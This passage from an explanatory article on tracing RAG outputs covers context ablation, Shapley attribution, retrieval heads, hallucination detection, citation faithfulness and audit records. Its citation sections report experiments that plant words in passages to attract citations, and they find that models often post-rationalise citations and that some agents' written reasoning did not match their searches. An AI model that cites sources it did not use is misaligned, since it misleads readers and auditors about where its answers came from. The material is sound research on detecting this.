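Context ablation can fail when two passages contain the same information and are removed one at a time. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 if the prompt contains either passage or both, and 0.2 if it contains neither. Removing either passage alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so the measured effect is log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0. An inspector who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. But removing both has an effect of log 0.9 − log 0.2, or about 1.50, and makes the answer 4.5 times less likely.

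Duplicates are common because a retriever selects passages that resemble the question, and such passages often resemble each other. This is a serious problem for anyone investigating a harmful answer, since passages that appear more than once in the database are the most likely to escape detection.

The opposite error occurs when answering a question requires two passages together. For example, a user might ask where a company's founder was born when one passage contains the founder's name and the other contains that person's birthplace. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.9 with both passages and 0.2 with only one or none. Removing either passage then has an effect of 1.50, so the two scores add up to 3.00, twice the effect of removing both.

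A second test can tell these cases apart. The operator adds one passage to a prompt that has no passages and measures how much the answer's probability rises. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, combines these tests by adding the passages one at a time in every possible order and averaging each one's contribution.

| Case | Effect of removing one passage | Effect of adding one passage alone | Shapley value of each passage |
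|---|---|---|---|
| Either passage is enough | 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| The model needs both | 1.50 | 0 | 0.75 |

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, so they don't miss duplicates or count the same effect twice. But they give two passages the same scores whether either one is enough to produce the answer or both are needed, so they don't show whether deleting one passage would change the answer. They also divide the credit among copies. If ten copies of a false claim are in the prompt and have a combined score of 1.5, each gets only 0.15 and may look unimportant. An operator would do better to group near-identical passages first and then remove the whole group.

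The other obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation requires the model's probabilities for every possible subset of the passages, which is 32 subsets for five passages and more than a million for 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates Shapley values for each document and output token, and describes this as feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also notes that treating documents as independent is unrealistic, because documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap.

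### Estimating influence with fewer runs

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, reduces the computation by testing only a small sample of subsets. It usually treats each sentence as a source, so a prompt with a few articles may contain a hundred sources. It removes a random selection of sentences, computes the probability of the original answer and repeats this several dozen times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the result from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the linear model is its influence score.

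In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed 32 runs, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98. The 32 runs were enough because most sentences have little effect on any given statement, and the fitting procedure pushes the weights of those sentences to zero.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets covering questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. They measured accuracy in two ways. First, they removed the highest-scoring sentences and recorded how much the answer's log probability fell. Second, they removed random sets of sentences and checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects. They report that ContextCite identified influential sentences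 effectively. When they kept only the most relevant sentences and had the model answer again, its answers improved on several question-answering benchmarks, which is indirect evidence that the scores are useful.

The linear model assumes that the effects of different sentences add up. They did in the Antarctica example, where removing both important sentences had about the same effect as the sum of removing each one separately. Duplicates violate this assumption. ContextCite works with log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of log probabilities. If we fit its linear model to all four subsets in the duplicate case, leaving out the step that pushes small weights to zero, both passages get a weight of 1.79. This is better than zero, because an inspector would at least notice them. But the fitted model predicts that removing one passage would lower the answer's probability from 0.96 to 0.79, when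 it would stay at 0.9. With neither passage, it predicts 0.38 instead of 0.2.

A later method, described in *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), does not use the linear model or require additional training. It identifies important sentences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. Any such method will still overlook duplicates if it removes only one sentence at a time.

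*Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) trains a separate model to estimate the value of a set of passages and calculates approximate Shapley values from a sample of passage orders. This requires fewer runs of the language model, but the accuracy of the scores depends on the separate model's estimates. *MaxShapley* (2025) divides credit between overlapping and complementary sources according to how well each one supports the main points of the answer. This is a sensible way to reward publishers whose work appears in AI search results, but a passage can support an answer without having influenced it.

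An operator of a RAG system that retrieves five passages may not need these shortcuts. Testing all 32 subsets is practical for a single disputed answer, and it directly shows which passages are duplicates and which act in combination. Approximations become necessary when the sources are individual sentences, or when the operator wants to check every answer.

### Attention heads that copy

Ablation requires extra runs and doesn't examine the model's internals. Other researchers have looked for components inside the network that carry information from the prompt to the answer. An operator who could monitor these components while the model writes might be able to tell from a single run whether it was using the retrieved passages.

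Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found attention heads that copy tokens from the input text into the output. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question that it could answer only from that sentence, not from its training. A head counted as copying a token if it gave its highest weight to a token in the hidden sentence and the model then wrote that same token. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence that it copied, averaged over about 600 tests per model.

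In models from four families (Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5), only about 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for calling them retrieval heads. Between 45 and 73% scored zero. Retrieval heads were very similar in models derived from the same base model, but not across families.

The scores show only that these heads attend to the right tokens when the model copies them. To test whether the model needs these heads, Wu and colleagues masked them (blocked their output). With the top 50 masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 at finding the hidden sentence. Masking the same number of random heads lowered scores much less. They also asked Mistral-7B-Instruct questions about recent news articles. Masking retrieval heads lowered its scores by 9.2% and 23.1% in two conditions, while masking random heads had no significant effect.

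The models still wrote fluently with their retrieval heads masked, but they made things up. For example, when a hidden sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco, a masked model recommended going to the beach instead. Masking had little effect when a model answered from knowledge stored in its weights, so the heads seem to be specific to using text in the prompt.

An active retrieval head doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though. In some of the errors the model made without masking, the heads were active but copied from the wrong part of the text. The definition also covers only exact copying, where the token a head attends to is the same as the one the model writes. A head that helps the model paraphrase would score zero.

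Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that the active heads change from one token to the next. They ran a similar test on five models, with random strings of characters as the hidden text. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were copying at any one time, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at some point. They measured the similarity between two sets of heads by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. The similarity between the active heads at one token and those at the next was only 0.28. The similarity between the active heads and the 20 heads that copy most often on average was 0.35. An operator who monitors a fixed list of retrieval heads would therefore miss many of the active heads.

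For each token, Lin and colleagues also ran the model once to find the active heads, then masked those heads and ran it again. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell much further than when they masked a similar number of random heads or heads from the fixed list. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because masking the heads that have just copied the correct token was always likely to reduce accuracy the most. But they also observed that other heads took over when the active ones were masked, though not enough to restore accuracy.

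Their claim that the model plans its retrieval has weaker support. They found a correlation of 0.915 between the model's internal state and the pattern of active heads two tokens later, but this figure is for the combination of measurements that correlates most strongly. They also did not alter the internal state to see whether the pattern would change.

Choosing heads for each token had mixed results in practice. Lin and colleagues used the heads to select which parts of a text the model could see when answering questions that require several facts. Llama-3.1-8B answered 45.6% correctly with heads chosen for each token, compared with 39.8% with a fixed list. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B did better with the fixed list, answering 42.8% correctly compared with 38.4%.

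### Separate scores for passages and weights

Retrieval heads show only how a model uses the retrieved passage, but a model can draw on both the passage and its parametric knowledge for the same token. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) scores the use of each separately to detect answers that contradict or go beyond the retrieved text even though the text is accurate and relevant.

The software calculates the external context score for each attention head. It takes the 10% of passage tokens with the highest attention weights, averages their internal states in the final layer, and measures how similar this average is to the internal state of the token the model is writing. A high score suggests that the information the head attended to reached the output.

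The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's next-token prediction. These layers sit between attention steps and seem to store much of a model's factual knowledge. The software converts the internal state just before and just after the layer into next-token probabilities, and the score is the difference between the two sets.

Sun and colleagues calculated both scores for answers by Llama-2-7B that human annotators had marked as truthful or hallucinated. In 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the average context score was higher for truthful answers. In the later feed-forward layers, the average parametric score was higher for hallucinated ones. The heads most strongly related to hallucination also tended to have weights suited to copying. Further analysis suggested that the heads usually attended to the right text and that the model more often lost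 the information later.

These findings are all correlations. Sun and colleagues then added noise to the attention of the copying heads and, separately, amplified the later feed-forward layers. Both changes reduced the likelihood of truthful answers more than the same changes to other heads and layers did. This shows that these components affect whether an answer is truthful, but not that the scores accurately measure how much of an answer came from the passages. The researchers call the scores proxies.

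The combined score detects hallucinations with moderate accuracy. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the RAGTruth dataset, ReDeEP's AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across three Llama models and two versions of the method. The better version scored higher than the best competing method by less than 0.02 on both Llama 2 models and by about 0.04 on Llama 3. An operator could use the score to choose which answers to check by hand, but would miss many hallucinations by relying on it alone.

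An inspector wants to know whether the model used the passages, but the detector predicts whether the answer agrees with them, because that is what the annotators judged. If the model gives a correct answer from its weights and a passage contains the same answer, the annotators would mark it as truthful. The two scores are also not shares of a whole, so an inspector can't use them to work out what percentage of a sentence came from the database, as the exact split in kNN-LM allows for a single token.

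### When the passage and the weights disagree

A clearer test uses passages that contradict what the model learned in training. If a passage gives a false answer and the model repeats it, the answer almost certainly came from the passage. If the model gives the true answer, that answer probably came from the weights.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, used prompts of this kind to re-examine three earlier studies. A typical prompt states that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then repeats the sentence without its last word, which the model has to supply. They tested 10,000 such prompts on GPT-2 and another 10,000 on Pythia-6.9B, using only facts that the model got right without the false statement. Both models are old and small by current standards.

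GPT-2 gave the true answer to only 412 of the prompts. Earlier research had identified two attention heads that favour the true answer. When Campregher and colleagues multiplied the attention these heads gave to the false word by ten, the number of true answers rose to 5,274. One natural interpretation is that the heads recall facts or reject falsehoods.

In a follow-up check, the prompt contained the true answer instead of the false one. Heads that suppress only false answers should have no effect here. But with the same tenfold increase, GPT-2 gave the correct answer less than 70% of the time, even though it was in the prompt. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy also fell below 70%. The heads evidently suppress copying whether or not the copied word is true.

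Strengthening such heads would therefore be a poor way to protect a RAG system from false documents, because it would also make the model less likely to repeat accurate ones. Sun and colleagues propose the opposite adjustment, which strengthens copying heads and weakens the later feed-forward layers when a hallucination seems likely. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers more truthful, but the passages in those tests were accurate. With a false passage, the same adjustment could make the model more likely to repeat the error.

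How much a model relies on its prompt also depends on the prompt's wording. When Campregher and colleagues rephrased the false statement so that it no longer matched the sentence GPT-2 had to complete, the number of true answers rose from 412 to 2,186 without any change to the attention heads. A test of whether a model follows retrieved passages should therefore include several phrasings of each fact.

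The subject of the question matters too, especially in the larger model. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the copied answer when the question was about a location and the true answer when it was about a language. Its average effect over all the prompts was close to zero, so it would seem irrelevant in a study that reported only averages.

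## Whether a model's citations name the text it used

Most people who use a RAG system can't remove a passage and rerun the model. They see an answer with a few citations and assume that each one shows where the information came from. Whether that is true depends partly on how the system adds the citations.

### How a citation gets into an answer

In the most direct method, the software numbers the passages in the prompt and instructs the model to put a passage's number in brackets after any statement it takes from that passage. The software does not check this number against what happened inside the network. Some systems add steps, such as Command R+, which Cohere trained for RAG. It predicts which passages are relevant and which to cite, writes the answer without citations, and then writes it again with them.

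Software can instead add citations to a finished answer by searching for a passage that matches each statement. This second search may return text that was never in the prompt. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design because they don't reflect how the model produced the answer. That description fits a search for matching text, but faithfulness depends more on how the passages are chosen than on when. A later step could use context ablation to choose which passages to cite, and those citations would reflect the passages' influence on the answer.

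### Correctness and faithfulness

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage influenced the statement. Wallat and colleagues formally define a citation as faithful if the model received the passage, the passage supports the statement, and the passage had a causal effect on the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model answers "Berlin" and cites a passage that gives Berlin as the capital, so the citation is correct. But almost any language model can answer this question from its weights. If the model did so and then cited the passage because it matched the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalisation. The output would be identical if the model had taken the answer from the passage, so nobody can tell the two cases apart by reading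 it. The model might also cite a passage about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin", and that citation would be both incorrect and unfaithful.

If a model misreads a passage, makes an error as a result and cites the passage, the citation identifies the cause of the error. It still doesn't count as faithful, because the passage doesn't support what the model wrote. For tracing errors, only the definition's requirement of influence matters.

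### How researchers score correctness

In the human test of correctness, called attribution to identified sources, an annotator decides whether the cited passage supports the statement. This can be difficult. In one of Wallat and colleagues' examples, the cited statement is only the word "tallest", and the annotator has to work out that the claim compares the emperor penguin with all other penguins. Under the guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators look for citations in earlier sentences and in the reference list, since a sentence's citation may not be next to it.

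Human judgement is slow, so many researchers use a language model or a smaller classifier to decide whether the cited passage implies the statement. They usually report citation precision, which is the share of citations that support their statements, and citation recall, which is the share of statements that have a correct citation. Suppose an answer contains five factual statements, four of them have one citation each, and three of those citations are correct. Precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/5. A model can raise its precision by citing only when the support is obvious, but its recall will probably fall.

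Researchers don't all use "precision" and "recall" in the same way. The precision test in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accepts a passage that supports some key points of a statement, so a citation could pass even if the passage gives a different date. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, define recall as the share of citations in a reference list that the system found. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when they have the same name.

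A set of citations can also score well on precision and still be useless. Wallat and colleagues describe a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* is in a coma. The answer has several citations for the book's title and for the word "novel", but none for "three months", which is what the user wanted to know. If the cited passages mention the novel, those citations are correct and raise the precision score.

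### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

The largest recent audit covers live web search, so its error rates may not apply to a fixed database. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied the summaries that Google places above its search results, with links to the pages they draw on. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, they submitted 55,393 trending queries on 19 topics from a location in the United States. An overview appeared for 13.7% of them. The researchers split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages it cited.

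The researchers found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. The pages conflicted with 4.1% and did not address another 7.0%. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The 7.0% is less certain because some of the missing support may have been in text that the researchers' software could not retrieve. A source's credibility was also largely unrelated to whether it supported the claim. If the same is true of fixed databases, an owner who vets every document can still get inaccurate citations.

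Longer research tasks seem to produce less reliable citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, using an agent the researchers built rather than the commercial products. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, but a language model acting as judge found support for only 39 to 77% of the cited claims. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls (searches and other actions) from 2 to 150, the share of GPT-5.4's cited claims judged to be supported fell from 79% to 17%. The scoring is strict, since a claim fails if the judge is uncertain. The software also applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover.

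Both studies measure correctness. If a model answered from its weights and then found a page that agreed, its citation would pass.

### Planting words to attract a citation

To detect post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command R+ would cite a passage just because it contained the right words. For each of 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, they retrieved 30 Wikipedia passages by matching words, reranked them with a second model and put the best five in the prompt. Command R+ then wrote an answer with citations.

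The researchers took a cited statement from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin". They added it to the end of a different passage and ran the model again with the altered passage in the prompt. The added words had no factual context around them, so the researchers reasoned that a model that cited this passage was matching words.

When the words were added to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages that the model had predicted to be relevant but had not cited, and 55% for passages it had already cited for something else. These figures cover only the cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer, 63 to 70% of the total.

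Wallat and colleagues say that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, which is a stronger claim than their experiment supports. The figure is how often the model cited passages that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, and ordinary prompts contain no such passages. The experiment also can't show that the answer came from the model's weights, because the model may have read it in the original passage and then cited the wrong one. It does show that a few matching words are often enough to attract a citation, which is a good reason not to treat citations as a record of what the model used.

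### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They instructed it to answer only from five numbered passages, to end each sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages did not contain the answer. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence of the model's answer into another passage.

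In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

Their improvement to the method was a control, in which they ran the model with the same passages but without the planted words. They then calculated

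attributable rate = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

For passages that the model had retrieved but not cited, the control rate is zero by definition. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and the model always chose the most probable token, so it would write its original answer again. For passages taken from unrelated questions, the control rate was also very low. Without the planted words, the model and three variants of it cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 runs.

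The control made a large difference for passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. When the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the model cited these passages in 100% of runs without the planted words, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited. The rate of 79 to 90% with the planted words therefore does not show that post-rationalisation is common. When they counted only citations attached to the relevant sentence, the attributable rate was 11 to 20%. Wallat and colleagues also matched citations to particular statements, so their 55% may not have this flaw, but they ran no control to check this.

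### One citation in seven

Khan and Bhuyan used about 500 questions from each of four datasets. They also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had made from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The rewards depended on a correct final answer and, for R-Search, also on steps in the search, but not on citations. The table gives the attributable rate for passages that the model had not cited before.

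| Dataset | Passages from | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan say that roughly one in seven of the original model's citations followed the planted words on Wikipedia-based questions. This fits the results on Natural Questions and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI was one in eleven. Across the three datasets, it was 145 of 1,123 citations, or closer to one in eight.

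These rates are far below the 57% for Command R+. The difference may be partly due to the format, since the planted passage had to replace the original citation here, whereas Command R+ could cite both passages for the same statement. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every sentence, including those in which the planted words did not reappear.

Training for correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. Search-R1 and ReSearch were statistically indistinguishable from the original model. R-Search had a higher rate on all four datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, so the tests could have missed a smaller improvement. The agents normally run their own searches, but the researchers turned this off so that every model had the same passages. Search-R1 declined to answer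 42% of the Natural Questions set, compared with 30% for the original model, so their rates cover somewhat different questions.

All four models have only 7 billion parameters, and most of the answers are short. On Natural Questions, the original model's usable answers averaged about 1.2 cited sentences. RAGTruth had longer answers and the lowest rates, but its passages also came from a different kind of source, so the cause of the low rates is unclear. Command R+ has 104 billion parameters but dates from 2024. Neither experiment shows how often a current frontier model would do this in a long report.

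Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge an alternative explanation, that once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. This does little to justify the Batman citation, because "Heath Ledger plays the" doesn't say which film he was in, but four words might fully state a simpler fact. The researchers did not check a sample by hand to see how often this happened.

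Even if every case is genuine, the one-in-seven figure measures how easily a citation moves to a different passage, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. That share could be lower, because ordinary passages contain no planted words. It could also be higher, because even when a citation doesn't move, the model may have answered from its weights and added the citation afterwards.

### What triggers a citation

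Experiments on a model's internals also suggest that shared words play a large part in citation. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice on each question, once with a passage that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant passage. They copied internal states from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence.

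One question asked for the capital of Uganda, and the relevant passage gave the answer, Kampala. The internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question strongly affected whether the model cited the passage, even though the question had the same wording in both runs. The model seemed to have detected that the name in the question also appeared in the passage. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. If the model cited the passage because it had taken the answer from it, one would expect that state to have a stronger effect.

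Strengthening or weakening the components the researchers had identified also changed how often the model cited. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. This is convincing evidence that the components control citations, but strengthening them doesn't make the citations faithful, because the model would cite more often whether or not it had used the passage.

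The main experiments tested one model on one short passage at a time and did not trace how the model produced its answers. A model could take an answer from a passage, but whether it cites that passage could still depend on matching names. The citation would then name the right passage without being a reliable sign that the model had used it.

### When correctness is enough

Someone who only wants to check a fact may not care how the model arrived at it. If a pharmacist opens the cited passage and finds the dose given in the answer, the dose is as reliable as the passage, whether the model read it there or learned it in training. People also often cite sources they didn't learn from. A doctor may have known a fact for years and look up a reference only when writing it down.

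Saxena and colleagues compared models that cite while writing with systems that add citations afterwards, mostly using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Human annotators found that the evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and in 69% of answers with citations written alongside the text. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, citing while writing scored higher on a combination of precision and recall (94% compared with 75%) but covered far fewer of the reference citations (27% compared with 74%). Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards in high-stakes settings such as medicine and law, a practice Wallat and colleagues call unfaithful by design. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Saxena and colleagues are concerned with whether a reader can verify the answer, and Wallat and colleagues with whether the citation explains where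 the answer came from.

A correct citation is usually enough for a reader who opens the passage and understands it. Wallat and colleagues point out that understanding it is difficult with complex legal and medical documents. A reader who can't judge the passage is likely to trust the answer because it has a citation, and that trust depends on the model having used the document.

Post-rationalisation may also affect which evidence a reader sees. If the retrieved passages disagree and the model already favours one answer, it may cite only the passage that supports that answer. The citation would be correct, but the reader would not learn about the disagreement.

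An auditor tracing an error needs faithful citations, which name the text the model used. Suppose a hospital's assistant recommends an outdated dose and cites an old guideline that gives the same dose. The citation is correct, so the hospital removes the guideline from its database. But if the model learned the dose in training or took it from a different passage, the assistant may still recommend it. The auditor should use context ablation to check whether the model used the guideline before deciding what to correct.

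### Training for faithful citations

Researchers have tried to train models to cite better, though this could make their answers less accurate. Saxena and colleagues list SelfCite (2025) among the methods that train a model further to improve its citations. Khan and Bhuyan discuss VERITAS (2025), whose developers found that the written reasoning of Search-R1 and ReSearch did not always match their searches, the information they retrieved or their answers.

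Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, tested the effect on accuracy directly. They trained Qwen2.5 models to write a plan, a list of the documents they would rely on, step-by-step reasoning with citations, and then an answer. The method, called CRAFT, rewards the model for following this format, listing the right documents and answering correctly. A larger language model also judges whether the parts are consistent and whether the cited documents support the reasoning.

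Liu and colleagues tested CRAFT on three sets of questions that require facts from several documents. With the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 35.8% to 53.1% on MuSiQue, from 56.5% to 64.1% on HotpotQA and from 57.9% to 78.2% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Much of this gain could come from training on such questions, so a fairer comparison is with a model they trained to write only the answer, which scored 50.0%, 59.8% and 60.3%. Asking for sources and reasoning did not reduce accuracy, and it helped considerably on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

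The proportion of outputs that the judge considered faithful also rose, from 58.5% to 83.9% on MuSiQue, and ended above 96% on the other two datasets. However, most of this improvement remained without the judge's reward, which raised accuracy and the faithfulness score by an average of less than two points each. When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate examples instead of rewarding it, the faithfulness score fell in 8 of 12 comparisons. The smallest CRAFT model, with 0.5 billion parameters, became less accurate on all three datasets, though its accuracy was already very low.

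The same judge model supplied the rewards and scored the results, which could have inflated the scores, but it agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on a sample of 500 outputs. The larger limitation is that Liu and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean that the reasoning is consistent and the documents support it. They state that they are not making a claim about how the model computed its answer. In Wallat and colleagues' terms, CRAFT mainly trains for correctness, so its results can't show what would be lost by training for causal faithfulness.

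Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model that answers from its weights should either say so or leave out the citation. A model trained to do this could still use everything it had learned, so it may avoid most of the loss of accuracy. Its citation recall would fall, however, and developers who judge their systems by recall would think the model had got worse.

Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test in training. The software would plant words from the model's answer in an uncited passage, run the model again and penalise it if the citation moved. This would be inexpensive because it needs no judge, but they have not tried it. A model might learn to ignore odd fragments at the end of a passage but still match words everywhere else, so developers would need a different test, such as context ablation, to check whether the training worked.

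## Tracing text to its source document and removing it

A citation gives the reader a passage to check. An auditor looking into a mistake also needs to know which document the passage came from, which version of it the database held and how the passage got into the prompt. The operator has to record this when the model answers, because it is often impossible to reconstruct later. The same records help with removal, because the operator has to find text before deleting it.

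### What a record must hold

An outsider who wants to repeat a search that a RAG system ran six months ago needs more than the user's question, because the database and the software may both have changed since. *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems* (2025) compared the causes of variation in retrieval and found that the choice of embedding model and the insertion of new data mattered most. Storing numbers at a different precision also shifted the embeddings. The approximate search algorithms could return identical results on every run.

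| Item in the record | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Snapshot of the database | New documents can push older ones down the ranking |
| Document identifiers and versions | A file can keep its name when its contents change |
| Retriever version, with its embedding model, precision and settings | A different embedding model gives different distances |
| The query as the retriever received it | Software may rewrite the user's question before searching |
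| Ranked neighbours and their scores | The list includes passages that narrowly missed the prompt |
| The full prompt | The instructions and the order of the passages can affect the answer |
| Model version | A newer version may answer the same prompt differently |
| Sampling settings, including any random seed | The software may choose a different word on each run |

An outsider can repeat the search with the first four items and check the result with the fifth. To repeat the answer, they also need the other three items and access to the model. If the provider has withdrawn that version of the model, nobody can rerun it, but the saved prompt still shows what the model received.

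A hospital or law firm can't give outsiders its whole database, but it could publish a hash of each document, which is a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. An outsider who later sees the document, for example under a court order, could then confirm that it is the version the model used.

### Following one wrong sentence back

Suppose a city's housing assistant tells a tenant, "You have 14 days to appeal a rent increase", but the limit changed to 30 days in March. The auditor opens the record for that answer and finds five passages in the prompt. The second gives 14 days, and its identifier leads to version 3 of a leaflet that the city added in January. The snapshot shows that the database also held version 4, which has the correct limit. But the retriever ranked version 4 seventh, and the software put only the top five passages in the prompt.

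The auditor then uses context ablation, running the model again without the second passage. If "14 days" becomes much less likely, the old leaflet caused the error and the city should delete it. The city can also search its records for every other answer whose prompt contained version 3. Searching only the citations would miss answers that relied on the leaflet without citing it. The city can then write to the tenants who may have missed their chance to appeal, which may be the most valuable use of the records.

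The same sentence could also be wrong for other reasons. The leaflet might read "Appeals close after 14 days, or 30 days for rent increases", and the software might have cut the passage off at the comma. If the prompt contained the correct limit, the model failed to use it correctly. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates the process into preparing documents, retrieving passages, packing them into the prompt and generating text, so that researchers can trace an error to one of these stages. It also warns that repeated runs can differ under a fixed configuration if randomised components change, so an auditor should repeat the test before blaming any stage.

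### Where the trail ends

An auditor can use the record to find the stored document, but not necessarily the origin of the claim. Finding the origin depends on the document's provenance (the recorded origin and history of its text), which is often incomplete.

Duplicates are the simplest problem. If the city's website, a staff manual and a newsletter all contain the leaflet's wording, the record shows which copy the retriever returned but not which one the others came from. If an employee pasted the sentence into the manual without naming the leaflet, nothing in the database connects the two, and the manual looks like an independent source that confirms the error.

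Text written by a language model can make this worse. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to draft a page of common questions, and the draft repeats the 14-day limit. The employee saves it in the database under their own name. The assistant can then retrieve the draft as a human-written document, and may still do so after the city deletes the leaflet. Operators can prevent this only by labelling machine-written text when they save it and recording which passages the model received.

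Tracing also stops working if removing the passages doesn't change the answer. The statement may then have come from the model's weights, and the retrieval record is of no further use. The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's federal and state data-protection authorities, describes this limit in its guidance for operators, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). It says that documenting the sources makes it possible to trace what went into the language model but doesn't make the model itself more transparent.

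### Searching the training data

To trace a statement that came from the weights, an auditor would have to search the model's training data, which few developers publish. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its OLMo models, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches it for exact matches with a model's answer. The largest of these models trained on 3.2 billion documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

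The search is fast because the software indexes the training text in advance. It sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it, much as a dictionary sorts words. To find the longest match that begins at a given word of the answer, the software looks up the answer from that word onwards. The index probably doesn't contain that whole passage, but one of the two entries on either side of where it would belong shares the longest possible opening with it. Each starting word therefore needs only one lookup. Finding a place in a sorted list of 4.6 trillion positions by repeatedly halving the list would take about 42 steps.

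No match can run past the end of a sentence, and the software then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. Of the rest, it keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the researchers' tests. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how many words they share with the whole conversation. In tests on 98 conversations, the search and retrieval took an average of 4.46 seconds.

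In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool found those words in the training data. A user can open the document, read the surrounding text and often follow a link to the original web page. This helps the user check the fact, but it doesn't show that the model learned the fact from that page. Many pages probably contain the same information, some in different words, and the tool finds only identical wording. If a phrase occurs in more than ten places, the tool picks ten at random, so the document that influenced the model most may not be shown. Liu and colleagues say that users should not interpret the documents as causes of the output, or as evidence or citations for it.

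For a retrieved passage, context ablation may take only a few seconds. The equivalent test for a training document requires retraining the whole model without it. Researchers can estimate the result with influence functions, which approximate how much each training document affected an output, but Liu and colleagues consider them intractable for trillions of tokens. It is therefore much easier to establish whether retrieved text caused an output than whether training text did, which is one of the strongest arguments for retrieval.

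An operator could use the same kind of index on a retrieval database. After tracing the 14-day limit to a sentence in the leaflet, the city could search for every other document that contains that exact sentence.

### When someone changes the names

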